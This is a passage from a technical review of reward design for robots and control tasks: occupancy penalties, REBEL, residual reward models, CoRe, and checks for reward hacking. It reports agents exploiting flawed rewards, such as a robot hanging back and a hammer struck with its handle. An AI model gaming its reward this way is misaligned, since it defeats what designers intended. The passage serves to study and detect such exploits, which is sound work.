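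$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The left side is the improvement in the ground truth, and the right side is the improvement in the training reward minus a penalty. The proof splits the standardised training reward into r times the ground truth and a remainder. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much the remainder's average can rise when the policy visits different states. A policy exploits the training reward by raising that average, so the penalty covers the worst case.

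With r = 0.8, the square-root term for the robot that doubles its time away from people is 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.2. If its training reward improves by 0.3 standard deviations, its ground-truth reward must improve by at least (0.3 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.125. For the robot that hangs back 90% of the time, the term is 1.6, so the theorem guarantees a benefit only if the training reward improves by more than 1.6 standard deviations. The term also grows as the correlation falls. At r = 0.3, it is 0.32 for the robot that doubles its time away from people, so an improvement of 0.3 no longer guarantees any benefit.

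The reference policy itself scores zero on the right side. Any policy that scores at least zero does no worse than the reference policy, so it can't be hacking its reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The theorem covers any training reward with the required correlation, including a combined one, but its conditions matter in practice:

- Nobody knows r exactly, because the ground truth is hidden. Collecting comparisons from the reference policy's own runs should help, since a reward that fits those runs well ought to correlate with what people want there.
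- The new policy may not visit any state and action that the reference policy never does. If the reference policy always takes the direct route, even the polite detour has an infinite penalty. A policy trained on the baseline alone may therefore need some randomness before it can serve as a reference.
- A guarantee against doing worse isn't a promise of doing better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases for every r between 0 and 1 where a better policy exists but nothing scores above zero. A poor reference policy also sets a low standard.

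To apply the penalty, the algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. This network's output estimates how many times as often the new policy visits each one as the reference policy does, and the algorithm subtracts a multiple of that ratio from the reward. Training alternates between the two networks.

The table below gives median ground-truth scores over five runs for four control tasks. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands, and higher is better for all tasks. Both penalties use the χ² divergence, and the occupancy penalty compares states and actions together.

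| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every unpenalised policy did worse than the reference policy, and every policy with the occupancy penalty did better, which is direct evidence about reward hacking. Penalising actions worked nearly as well in the traffic task but did not improve on the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Even the occupancy penalty achieved only a small part of the possible improvement in the pandemic task, perhaps because much better behaviour would have differed too much from the reference policy.

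Each method's figures use the penalty strength that did best on the ground truth, which a designer wouldn't have. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than action penalties. All four tasks used hand-written rewards. The only test with a learned reward was on a language model that gives a single response, where the two penalties are equivalent.

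### Regularising the learned reward

A designer can also apply a penalty earlier, while fitting the preference reward. *REBEL* (Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that the reward shapes the policy and so also determines which clips people compare next. Standard methods don't account for this when fitting the reward.

Accounting for it exactly would mean differentiating through the whole of policy training, which is far too expensive for large networks. Chakraborty and colleagues replace that calculation with a constraint, turn the constraint into a penalty, and drop one term by assuming that rewards are never negative. What remains is a small change to the usual fitting problem:

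$$\min_{\hat r}\;\text{loss}(\hat r)+\lambda\,P(\pi)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on people's comparisons. P(π) is the agent's own value, meaning the current policy's expected return under the reward r̂ being fitted, and λ sets how strongly it counts. In this form, the reward model gives the agent's current behaviour a high score only if the comparisons support it. For instance, when the feeding arm starts moving behind the person's head, the P(π) term would lower the reward there unless people's choices justified it. This protects the fit of the learned reward but does not use the baseline objective.

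The assumption about negative rewards matters because comparisons don't determine the constant part of a reward. Without a lower limit, the fit could reduce P(π) indefinitely by making all rewards more negative.

A more basic problem is that the paper derives the formula above but explains it as a term with the opposite effect, one that favours rewards under which the current policy scores highly. Such a term would keep the new reward closer to the old one and could reinforce an exploit the agent had already found. Anyone who wants to use the method should check the sign in the code.

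Chakraborty and colleagues tested REBEL on simulated locomotion, with a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. The walker's tasks included standing, walking and running. Scripted teachers supplied the preferences, with mistakes and short-sightedness built in to make them more like people. The learning curves, from three runs per task, show that REBEL learned faster and reached a higher ground-truth return than PEBBLE, a standard preference method, and than PEBBLE with data augmentation. The higher return could come from less reward hacking or equally from faster learning, and the experiments don't separate the two.

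## Learning a correction on top of the baseline

Weights, floors and penalties all leave the baseline objective as its designers wrote it. They change how much it counts, but if people's choices contradict it, the mistake stays in the reward. A residual is a learned term that corrects the mistake itself. In *Residual Reward Models*, which came out in 2025 and has since gone through a revision, Cao and colleagues train the robot on

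$$\hat r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big)$$

where r₀ is the baseline objective, s the state, a the action, and r′ a neural network that they fit to comparisons. The baseline itself never changes. The network takes the baseline's value as an input alongside the state and the action. It can therefore learn a rule such as "the higher the baseline, the more to subtract" without first having to reconstruct the formula from joint positions.

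### Deriving the objective

Without some limit, the residual could grow until the baseline no longer mattered. Cao and colleagues use Bayes' rule to justify keeping it small. They assume, before anyone compares any clips, that the true reward r is probably close to the baseline. Formally, r follows a Gaussian distribution with mean r₀ and standard deviation τ, where a small τ expresses a lot of trust in the baseline. Given a set of comparisons D, the most probable reward maximises

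$$\log P(D\mid r)\;-\;\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\|r-r_0\|^2$$

The double bars stand for a sum of squares over states and actions. The first term is minus the cross-entropy loss from the Bradley-Terry model, and r − r₀ is the residual. Flipping the signs therefore gives a problem to minimise:

$$\min_{r'}\;\text{loss}(r_0+r')+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\|r'\|^2$$

In the revised paper's appendix, one line of the derivation has a plus sign before the squared term in the first formula. The sign must be a minus, because a plus would make rewards more probable the further they were from the baseline.

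Suppose two clips, each one step long, have baseline rewards of 3 and 1, and τ is 1. If a person prefers the second clip once, the best residual narrows the gap from 2 to about 0.7. After two such answers the clips tie, and after three the second clip leads by about 0.4. Designers who trust the baseline more can set a smaller τ, so that overturning it takes more evidence. With τ at 0.5, a tie would take eight answers.

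The experiments don't use this penalty, however. Cao and colleagues replace it with a tanh function at the end of the network, which limits the output to between −1 and 1. Enough evidence can overcome the penalty but not this bound. With baseline rewards of 3 and 1, for example, no number of answers can put the second clip ahead, because the residual can change the gap by at most 2. Within the bound, corrections aren't penalized, so a single answer can move the reward as far as a hundred can. The Gaussian argument is a good reason to keep the residual small, but it doesn't determine where the bound should be.

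### The training loop

Cao and colleagues build mainly on PEBBLE, the standard preference method that REBEL was also tested against.

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm stores each step with its baseline reward and its combined reward.
2. At fixed intervals, the algorithm draws pairs of 50-step segments from this store. A person or a scripted teacher picks the better segment in each pair.
3. The algorithm refits the residual by putting the sum of baseline and residual into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the residual's parameters change.
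4. It recomputes the combined reward of every stored step, so that old experience counts at its new value.
5. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that learns from stored experience, updates the policy, and the robot returns to step 1.

PEBBLE first has the robot explore without any reward, to make the early clips more varied. Cao and colleagues skip this exploration phase because the baseline already guides the robot towards the task, which makes the clips easier to judge. When they set the baseline to zero, their method did slightly worse than PEBBLE, which they attribute to skipping it.

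### The weight hidden in the bound

A bound of 1 means nothing until the baseline has a scale. The revised paper normalises it:

$$N(r_0)=\frac{r_0-\mu}{\sigma}$$

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the baseline's values during training. Now take two transitions x and y, a transition being a single step of the robot, and suppose that x has the higher baseline reward. The residual can add at most 1 to y and take at most 1 from x. It can therefore reverse their order only if

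$$N(r_0(x))-N(r_0(y))<2$$

The learned correction can reverse the baseline's ranking only if the two baseline rewards, in their original units, differ by less than two standard deviations. For example, if the baseline is minus the distance to an object and its standard deviation is 10 centimetres, people's choices can rank a position above one that is closer to the object only if the difference in distance is less than 20 centimetres.

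The bound also limits how much baseline return a whole policy can lose, as the weight did for the weighted sum. With a discount factor of 0.99, the residual can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 200, so a policy that maximises the combined reward can lose at most 200 in normalised baseline return. The combined reward is twice a weighted sum with w = 0.5, with the residual in place of the preference reward. Rescaling the residual changes that weight, just as rescaling the preference reward did.

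How much a residual of this size can correct depends on how the baseline's rewards are distributed. Suppose the delivery robot's baseline is 0 at most steps and −100 for a collision, and collisions happen at one step in a hundred. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is about 10, so after normalisation a collision scores about 10 less than an ordinary step. The residual is too small to make a collision score better than an ordinary step, but over several steps it can outweigh the collision penalty. If the route with the collision earned a residual of 1 at every step and the safe route earned −1, the collision route would have the higher total reward after six steps.

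A faulty bonus of 100 at one step in a hundred is just as hard to remove at the step where the robot collects it. The residual would instead have to lower the reward over many surrounding steps, which it can do only if the network can recognise them. In the revised paper's appendix, Cao and colleagues warn that preferences can't correct a baseline whose values are too large.

Normalising on the robot's own runs can also shift the balance during training, in this case towards the baseline. If the standard deviation of the arm's distances falls from 20 centimetres to 5 and the algorithm normalises with the new value, each centimetre counts four times as much, while the residual's bound stays the same. The appendix describes the normalisation differently from the main text, so anyone reusing the method should check the code to see when and how it happens.

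### Learning speed in simulation

The main experiments cover eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In four tasks an arm works a button, a puck or a door, in two a robot walks, and the other two are arm tasks with camera images as input. A scripted teacher labelled the pairs. In the four arm tasks without images, it labelled 50 every 5,000 steps.

Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of baseline. For the arm, the hand-written baseline was the negative sum of the distance from hand to object and the distance from object to goal. GPT-5 wrote the second kind as code, and the researchers kept the best of five candidates. They obtained the third by inverse reinforcement learning from 50 demonstrations.

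All three led to faster learning than PEBBLE. In the four arm tasks without images, the rewards from GPT-5 did best, followed closely by the hand-written ones. The inferred rewards did somewhat worse, probably because the demonstrations covered too few situations. In the walking tasks, GPT-5's rewards led to slower learning than the hand-written ones. With camera images, the inferred rewards did best, but they had an advantage because the policy also inherited the image-processing network trained with them. When every method was given that network in the 2025 version, the hand-written baselines did better than the inferred one.

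In a door-unlocking test, policies trained on a baseline alone reached at most 60% success, and adding the residual raised this to 100%. In several other arm tasks, the full distance formula was enough by itself, leaving the residual little to correct. In the image tasks, where the formula had no access to the object's current position, policies trained on the baseline alone almost never succeeded.

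Keeping the baseline fixed also seems to matter. Cao and colleagues took the reward inferred from demonstrations for the button task and fine-tuned its parameters on comparisons. Success stalled at 20%, but reached 100% when they froze the same reward and added a residual on top. They suggest that switching from one loss function to another destabilises the network. Marta and colleagues saw a similar failure when they retrained the drawer-closing reward on a few new comparisons.

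The 2025 version has the most useful evidence on what to put in a baseline. It reports six tests with fewer or less frequent labels, five on the button task and one on sweeping a puck into a hole. The table shows final success rates averaged over the six tests.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no baseline | 70.2% |
| Residual on a reward inferred from demonstrations | 74.7% |
| Residual on object-to-goal distance only | 88.6% |
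| Residual on hand-to-object distance only | 96.6% |
| Residual on both distances | 98.0% |

The hand-to-object distance is useful because the arm has to reach the object before it can do anything else. Without help at that stage, most early clips show an arm waving in empty space, which gives a teacher little to compare. Designers who can only write part of a baseline should probably write the part that covers the first stage of the task. A poor baseline can also hurt performance. With only 1,000 labels on the button task, the residual on the inferred reward reached 45.6%, while PEBBLE reached 59%.

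### Reversed baselines and wrong labels

To test a very bad baseline, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the distance formula, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away from the object. Training on this baseline alone failed. With the residual added, the arm still reached 100% success, and the combined reward agreed with the teacher on nearly all comparisons within 50,000 steps.

This is plausible because a formula with the wrong sign contains as much information as one with the right sign. The residual network receives the formula's value as an input, so it only needs to learn that low values are good. But the residual is still bounded, so it can reverse the entire ordering only if the baseline's values span less than 2. In the door-unlocking task, the reversed baseline slowed learning to below PEBBLE's speed.

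A random baseline tests something different, because it gives the network nothing to invert. Cao and colleagues also ran this test and list robustness to noisy baselines among their main findings. Neither case is much like the mistakes designers usually make. For instance, the average-speed reward for highway traffic is right in most situations but wrong on the ramp, so no single rule about its value will fix it.

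They also tested the method with some wrong labels from the teacher, this time building it on MRN, which uses the agent's own estimates of future return to help fit the reward. With 10% of the labels wrong, the success rate was 98.8% with the residual and 16.0% without a baseline. With 15% wrong, it was 46.0% against 2.3%. So the baseline gave a lot of protection at 10%, but much less at 15%.

That result depends on the underlying method. In the 2025 version, which used PEBBLE, the best residual variants reached about 34% on the button task with 10% wrong labels, compared with 18% for PEBBLE. The researchers concluded then that their method could not fully deal with mistaken labels. One possible reason is the way the baseline enters the Bradley-Terry model. If two 50-step segments differ by an average of 0.5 per step in normalised baseline reward, their sums differ by 25, which makes the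 predicted preference practically certain. A wrong label then adds about 25 to the loss, and its gradient on the residual is about as large as a single label can produce. The bound on the residual limits the damage, but the residual can still learn a wrong correction within that bound.

### Volunteers and a physical arm

Nearly all of these labels came from scripts. In one small test, five volunteers compared animations of an arm opening a window, with 20 queries every 10,000 steps and 400 in total. The residual method learned faster from their answers than PEBBLE did.

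However, the screen also displayed each segment's cumulative reward to guide volunteers who couldn't decide. Cao and colleagues defend this by noting that people didn't simply follow the number, and they show comparisons in which most people chose the segment with the lower one. But when volunteers did rely on it, their answers carried information from a reward function that wouldn't exist for a new household task. The test shows that the method can run on human input, but is weak evidence of how well it learns from human judgement alone.

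Cao and colleagues trained policies in a simulator using scripted preferences, then copied them to a real Franka arm without further training. They ran 20 trials for each of three training runs. For pushing a cube and for picking one up and carrying it to a target, they deliberately used an incomplete baseline that contained only the distance from hand to cube.

| Task | Simulated steps | Success with residual | Success with PEBBLE |
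|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 600,000 | 70% | 50% |
| Push | 800,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 600,000 | 85% | 0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 800,000 | 95% | 0% |

In the pushing task, the residual mostly sped up learning, since PEBBLE had nearly caught up by 800,000 steps. In Pick-and-Reach, PEBBLE never succeeded, perhaps because random movement rarely leads to a grasp.

These experiments measure learning speed and task success, but not reward hacking. A success rate of 60% could mean that the arm had found a way to collect baseline reward without unlocking the door, or that it hadn't finished learning. The reversed baseline comes closest to testing an exploitable reward, but nobody would deploy a formula that rewards an arm for avoiding its task. Testing whether residuals stop reward hacking requires plausible baselines that agents are known to exploit.

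### The case against separate objectives

Cao and colleagues object that the method of Marta and colleagues treats the baseline as a competing objective, so designers have to tune weights by hand to find a good trade-off. They argue that a residual removes this tuning because it treats the baseline as a first guess and corrects its errors.

This is partly true. Because the residual only has to correct the baseline, it largely avoids the double counting that a separately fitted preference reward can cause. The same bound of 1 also worked well enough for hand-written, generated and inferred baselines.

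The claim that nothing needs tuning goes too far, though. The bound and the normalisation together set how much the baseline counts relative to people's choices, and the default is equivalent to a weight of 0.5. That default suited tasks where the baseline was helpful but incomplete. A designer whose baseline contains a collision penalty may want a tighter bound, and one who suspects the baseline is badly wrong may want a looser one. Both would have to choose the bound, and the methods for choosing a weight apply here too.

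The baseline's scale now also determines how strongly the Bradley-Terry model favors one answer over another before it is fitted to any human preferences. When the preference reward is fitted separately, designers can change the weight without changing the model of human choice. With a residual, doubling the baseline raises the probability that the model initially assigns to people preferring the option the baseline scores higher.

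The experiments can't settle the dispute, because the main comparison methods, PEBBLE, SURF and MRN, have no baseline objective. Comparing against them mostly shows that a baseline helps. A direct test would give a weighted sum the same baseline and the same preference comparisons. Combining the two parts into one reward also limits designers, because a residual with a fixed bound gives them a single policy rather than a range to choose from.

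### Letting models write the baseline and judge the clips

AI models can also supply both parts of the reward. In *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, ICML 2026), a language model writes the baseline as code and a vision-language model compares the clips. The method alternates between two kinds of update while the robot trains.

To produce the baseline, GPT-4.1 mini writes four new candidate reward functions in each of five rounds. It receives the task description, the state variable definitions, the current best reward function and training statistics. The method keeps the candidate that agrees with the largest share of the preference labels collected so far. *Eureka* instead trains a policy on each candidate and keeps the one whose policy completes the task best.

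Ni and colleagues chose agreement partly because selecting by completion rate can favour an exploit. In one task, the robot is supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail with the hammer's head. A reward function with one term for the hammer and one for the nail gets the best completion rate when the nail term dominates, but the robot may then strike the nail with the handle. The benchmark's own sparse reward, given only for success, led to the same behaviour. Its success rate on the task was 60.7% according to the results table and 66.7% according to the text. Checking agreement also takes much less computation, because it needs no policy training.

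For the residual, Gemini 2.0 Flash receives a start image, a goal image and three frames from each of two clips. It describes the frames, scores each one's progress from start to goal, and then picks a clip or gives no preference. A second network learns from these labels, taking camera images directly as input. An extra loss term makes its rewards follow the progress scores within a clip, which helps it identify which frames led to the preference.

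The method clips both rewards to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 and adds them. Two baseline values can therefore differ by at most 1, and the residual can change that difference by up to 1. This means the residual can reverse, or at least cancel, the baseline's ranking of any two values. Under normalisation, the residual could not offset the baseline's extreme values.

Clipping has a cost of its own. Ni and colleagues print one of the generated rewards, for sweeping a cube into a hole:

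$$r=\big(e^{-d_1/0.5}-0.5\big)+\big(e^{-d_2}-0.5\big)$$

Here d₁ is the distance from cube to hole and d₂ is the distance from hand to cube. When the hand is at the cube, the second bracket is 0.5, and the total exceeds 0.5 once the cube is within about 0.35 metres of the hole. If the method clips this total as the paper describes, the baseline adds no reward for sweeping the cube any closer, so the residual has to supply it.

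### Results with two imperfect parts

Ni and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks, seven of which involve rigid objects, and ran each task three times. The table gives success rates for four of the rigid-object tasks and the average for all seven. The baseline was taken after four rounds of revision.

| Task | Baseline alone | Residual alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 59.3% | 8.7% | 100% |
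| Dial turn | 89.0% | 36.0% | 98.0% |
| Hammer | 54.0% | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Peg insertion | 88.0% | 36.0% | 100% |
| Average of seven | 83.4% | 59.0% | 99.0% |

*Eureka* averaged 75.5% on the same seven tasks, and the benchmark's own detailed reward averaged 99.3%. Using a stronger model for only one part didn't close the gap. On the hammer task, GPT-5.4 raised the baseline's success only from 54.0% to 54.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash raised the residual's from 49.3% to 62.6%. These results are good evidence that the two parts make different errors, at least on these tasks.

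The other three tasks use cloth, rope and water, whose state is harder to describe in a formula. On these tasks, the residual alone did better than the baseline alone, and the combination did better than either. The combination also did better than the benchmark's detailed reward on the rope, but worse on the cloth and the water.

For five tasks, the researchers rebuilt a real scene in simulation, trained policies there and ran each one 20 times on a physical arm. Policies trained with the combined reward succeeded in 90% of trials with the drawer, 70% with the dial and 80% with the hammer, compared with 80%, 45% and 35% for the best of the other methods. They also folded cloth with an average error of 3.2 centimetres, compared with 4.5 for the next best method.

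Like Cao and colleagues' experiments, these measured success and speed. The robot's use of the hammer handle is a real example of reward hacking, but Ni and colleagues don't report how often it happened under each method, so the size of the improvement on that fault is unknown.

### When no person specifies or judges

The abstract of *CoRe* describes the resulting policies as preference-aligned and the method as free of human involvement. A person still has to write the task description, supply the goal image and define the state variables, but no human judges the robot's behaviour.

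The labels are noisy. The vision-language model picked the clip that was really closer to completing the task on 51.5% of pairs, picked the wrong clip on 15.0%, and had no preference on 33.5%. The method evidently tolerates this noise, but when the model did pick a clip, it was wrong about 23% of the time, even though the question had a factual answer.

A more serious limitation is that the model is instructed to judge clips by their closeness to the goal image and told that only progress matters. A person might prefer the slower or gentler of two clips, or the one where the arm stays clear of a glass, but the instructions exclude such preferences. The researchers also made the robot arm transparent in the images, because the model interpreted the scene better without it. A reward learned from such images can't penalise what the arm does on its way, however good the labels are. For the feeding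 robot, it could reflect whether the food reached the mouth but not whether the arm's elbow struck the person.

The baseline and the residual are also less independent than they would be if people had written the baseline. The same labels are used to choose the baseline and train the residual, so a systematic error in the labels can affect both. If the vision-language model mistook a cube behind the hole for a cube in it, the search would favour reward functions that matched the wrong labels, and the residual would learn the same mistake. Ni and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that biases and inaccuracies in the models may carry over into rewards and policies.

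Using a model instead of a person to label the pairs would save less than an hour of human work per task. The method used 500 labels for each rigid-object task and 150 to 200 for each of the others. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person could answer all 500 in 25 to 42 minutes. Before the robot trains on the model's labels, people could at least label a sample of the same pairs, with the arm visible and without instructions to look only at progress, and compare their answers with the model's.

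## Checking the trained policy for reward hacking

A combined reward can keep rising while the robot's behaviour gets worse. Designers of a real robot have no ground-truth reward that would reveal this, but they can use four other checks. Two are done during training and mainly take people's time, while the others are done after training and require mostly computing time.

### Logging returns and judgements separately

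Suppose the delivery robot trains with a weight of 0.75 on the preference reward. At regular checkpoints, the designers record its average baseline return, its average preference return and the weighted sum of the two. They also show people pairs of complete runs, one by the current policy and one by a saved policy that always takes the direct route, and count how often people prefer the current policy's run. The log below is invented and uses the returns from the earlier example.

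| Training steps | Behaviour | Baseline return | Preference return | Combined return | People prefer the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct route | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 100,000 | Half direct, half polite detour | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 70% |
| 200,000 | Polite detour | 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 90% |
| 300,000 | Half polite detour, half hanging back | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 50% |
| 400,000 | Hanging back | 1 | 9 | 7.0 | 10% |

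The combined return rises at every checkpoint, although the robot gets worse after 200,000 steps. Only people's judgements change direction at that point. The baseline return falls from the start, even while the robot is learning the politeness the designers want, so a falling baseline return doesn't prove reward hacking.

The separate returns help locate the fault. Here the preference return rises as approval falls, so the agent is probably exploiting the preference reward. In the highway example, average speed would rise as approval fell, which would suggest that the fault is in the baseline. If the combined return falls along with approval, the training algorithm may be failing.

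People have to judge new runs at each checkpoint, because the policy may no longer behave as it did in the runs they judged earlier. Fifty judgements are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 50%, where the standard errors are about 4 and 7 percentage points, but not to distinguish 90% from 80%. Designers can also rescore a saved set of runs each time they refit the preference reward, to distinguish a change in the reward's scale from a change in the policy's behaviour.

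Ibarz and colleagues saw the same pattern in Atari games, where the game score served as the ground truth. In three games, when they trained agents on a fixed learned reward, the predicted reward rose while the score collapsed. Even when they kept updating the learned reward, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels.

### Collecting comparisons throughout training

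New comparisons of the policy's current behaviour can reveal exploits that earlier comparisons didn't cover. Refitting the preference reward to the new comparisons can remove the incentive for those exploits.

The main evidence is a 2018 Atari experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. They first trained agents on nine games while a scripted teacher supplied up to 6,800 labels. They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agents did much worse than the original ones in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and didn't do significantly better in any game, even though a fixed reward might be expected to be easier to learn from than a changing one.

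The frozen runs had no new labels and also started with a new agent, so either change could explain the result. The learned reward might have suited only the agent that trained alongside it. Freezing the reward while continuing to train the original agent could separate the two explanations.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends asking for preferences over the current policies' trajectories, because learned rewards don't always generalise well to the environment's dynamics. The recommendation supports the design, but the paper doesn't test it against frozen feedback.

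Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that continuing feedback may not be enough. Their repair method learns a correction to a flawed baseline objective from comparisons between the current policy and a reference policy. One of the methods they tested it against learned a reward from scratch, with 361 new comparisons collected in each round.

In the tomato-watering task, this comparison method still failed after about 1,800 comparisons, or five rounds. Runs that visited more tomatoes had always won the comparisons, so the learned reward function rewarded the agent for every step it spent on a tomato square. The ground truth rewarded only the first visit to each tomato, but the agent stayed on one tomato to collect the learned reward. Later comparisons improved its behaviour, but further rounds made it worse again.

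The two results are compatible because new comparisons can correct an exploit after it appears, but the next refit of the reward model may introduce another. If the labelling budget runs out before the new exploit is corrected, the final policy may be one of the worst. Designers should therefore save the policy from every round and use human judgements to choose among them.

The choice of which runs to compare also matters. In the same task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a residual that learned only from pairs of the current policy's runs. All these runs headed for the sprinkler, where the flawed baseline gave a false reward, and differed only in how many tomatoes they passed on the way. The residual raised the reward for those few tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. Comparing the current policy's runs with those of a different policy can show people what the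 current policy is missing.

Pairs of the current policy's own runs can still be useful. In the pandemic task, using them for half of each batch in the repair method made results worse early on but eventually better than without them. The same mix made early results worse in the tomato task and later results worse in the insulin task.

### Training a new policy on the final reward

A policy can behave well even if the reward it trained on is unreliable, because it may have learned good behaviour from earlier versions of the reward. The final version may never have been used to train a policy from scratch. Designers can test this version by freezing it, training new policies on it from random starting weights, and judging the results as before.

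McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this test using scripted labels and a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that total training ranged from one million to eight million steps while the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

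The original policies did better with more training, but the new policies did worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the preference data caused this. With eight million steps, the original policy was already good when the researchers sampled most of its clips, so the comparisons contained little about the transition from bad running to good. The reward model could then tell good runs apart but would give poor guidance to a policy that still ran badly. The researchers saw no significant effect of the same kind in small grid worlds.

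One of those grid worlds had two rooms joined by a doorway, with reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely left that room, so the data contained little information about the outer one, and a single reward network sometimes gave squares there a high reward by accident. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original, because the accidental high values partly cancelled out.

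The averaging hardly changed how well the original policies performed, so testing only those policies would not have shown which reward could reliably train new ones.

McKinney and colleagues concede that designers who only need a policy for the exact training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward. The test matters more if designers plan to reuse the reward with a larger network, a better algorithm or a new version of the robot. Retraining may also reveal exploits that did not appear in the first set of policies.

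The repaired rewards of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues passed a version of this test. New policies trained on these rewards with different random seeds were nearly optimal in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. A baseline objective should help here because it can score clumsy behaviour from early in training that the preference comparisons left out, but neither study tested this directly by retraining with and without a baseline.

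The weights a policy starts from also affect how hard the test is. During the repair, policies in these three tasks started from the reference policy's weights, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the retrained policies did too. If they did, they skipped much of the early stage of training that caused problems in the HalfCheetah experiment.

Starting training from a reference policy can hide reward hacking. In the tomato task, the researchers used random starting weights because policies that started from the reference policy didn't exploit even the unrepaired baseline. Designers who always start from a trained policy should include some runs with random starting weights in this check.

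Training one new policy isn't enough to check a reward. If the reward misleads one new policy in five, three retrainings will all succeed about half the time, and designers would need 11 for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. With a slow simulator, 11 retrainings may take too long, and designers should then treat a pass from fewer retrainings as weak evidence.

### Training for longer than planned

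Some exploits appear only after more training. In Pan and colleagues' Atari case, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The simplest check is to freeze the final reward, continue training well past the planned stopping point and keep recording people's judgements.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with their repaired rewards, using the ground truth instead of people's judgements. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task. In the insulin task, it eventually deteriorated when training ran substantially longer than during the repair.

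Training during the repair was fairly short. To save time, the researchers trained policies for less than Laidlaw and colleagues had on the same simulators. In the insulin task, each policy trained for 1.5 million steps, or about 260 full-length simulated runs. A policy that trains for longer may find errors in the reward that no earlier policy found.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training the final policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is a sensible safeguard, but it only works while everything else stays the same, because a larger network or a faster algorithm could reach the same exploit in fewer steps. It would be safer to save policies throughout the longer run and find where people's approval starts to fall. Designers can then use a policy from well before that point, or collect comparisons on later policies and refit the preference reward.

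Longer training can miss an exploit because the agent may have learned to behave well and stopped exploring, while a new agent trained on the same reward might find it. Retraining and longer training can therefore give different results, and the insulin reward passed the retraining check but failed when training ran longer.

### An audit of the main studies

Few of the studies of combined or learned rewards for robots and control tasks ran checks like these. In the table below, "runs" means independent training runs with different random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the network's starting weights.

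| Study | Tasks | Who labelled | Runs | Robot or simulation | Measured reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Traffic, pandemic, insulin, tomatoes | Script | 3, later 9 | Simulation | Yes |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The same four, with another tomato layout | Nobody; hand-written rewards | 5 | Simulation | Yes |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games | Mostly a script, some people | 3 | Simulation | Yes, with frozen rewards |
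| McKinney and colleagues | HalfCheetah, grid worlds | Script | 10 rewards with 5 retrainings each; 20 in the two-room grid | Simulation | Yes, as failure on retraining |
| *Residual Reward Models* | Arm and walking tasks | Script; five volunteers on one task | 10; 5 with volunteers | Trained in simulation, some policies tested on a real arm | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Arm tasks | Vision-language model | 3 | Trained in simulation, some policies tested on a real arm | No |
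| Chakraborty and colleagues | Walking and running | Script with built-in mistakes | 3 | Simulation | No |
| Merk and colleagues | Acrobatic drone flight | Script; one engineer | 3 | Trained in simulation, some policies tested on a real drone | No |

None of the four studies that measured reward hacking used a physical robot.

The revised version of *Residual Reward Models* reports five training runs with 20 trials each for its real-arm results, but some of its success rates, such as 93.3%, are impossible with 100 trials. They fit 60 trials, so the averages seem to cover only three runs.

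### What scripted labels leave out

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent trained on a learned reward can score badly:

- The reward model doesn't fit the labels.
- The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
- People label some pairs wrongly.
- People want something different from the known reward.

A scripted teacher that makes no mistakes rules out the last two problems, so it is a good test of whether a method can recover a known goal from answers that fit its assumptions. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work with people. Passing is weaker evidence that it will work, because both problems return when real people give the answers.

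In the Atari study, when contractors labelled clips instead of a script, performance was similar in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Although the researchers had told them to judge only the visible outcome, the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in promising directions, which a script that labels clips by the game score wouldn't do. This created "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

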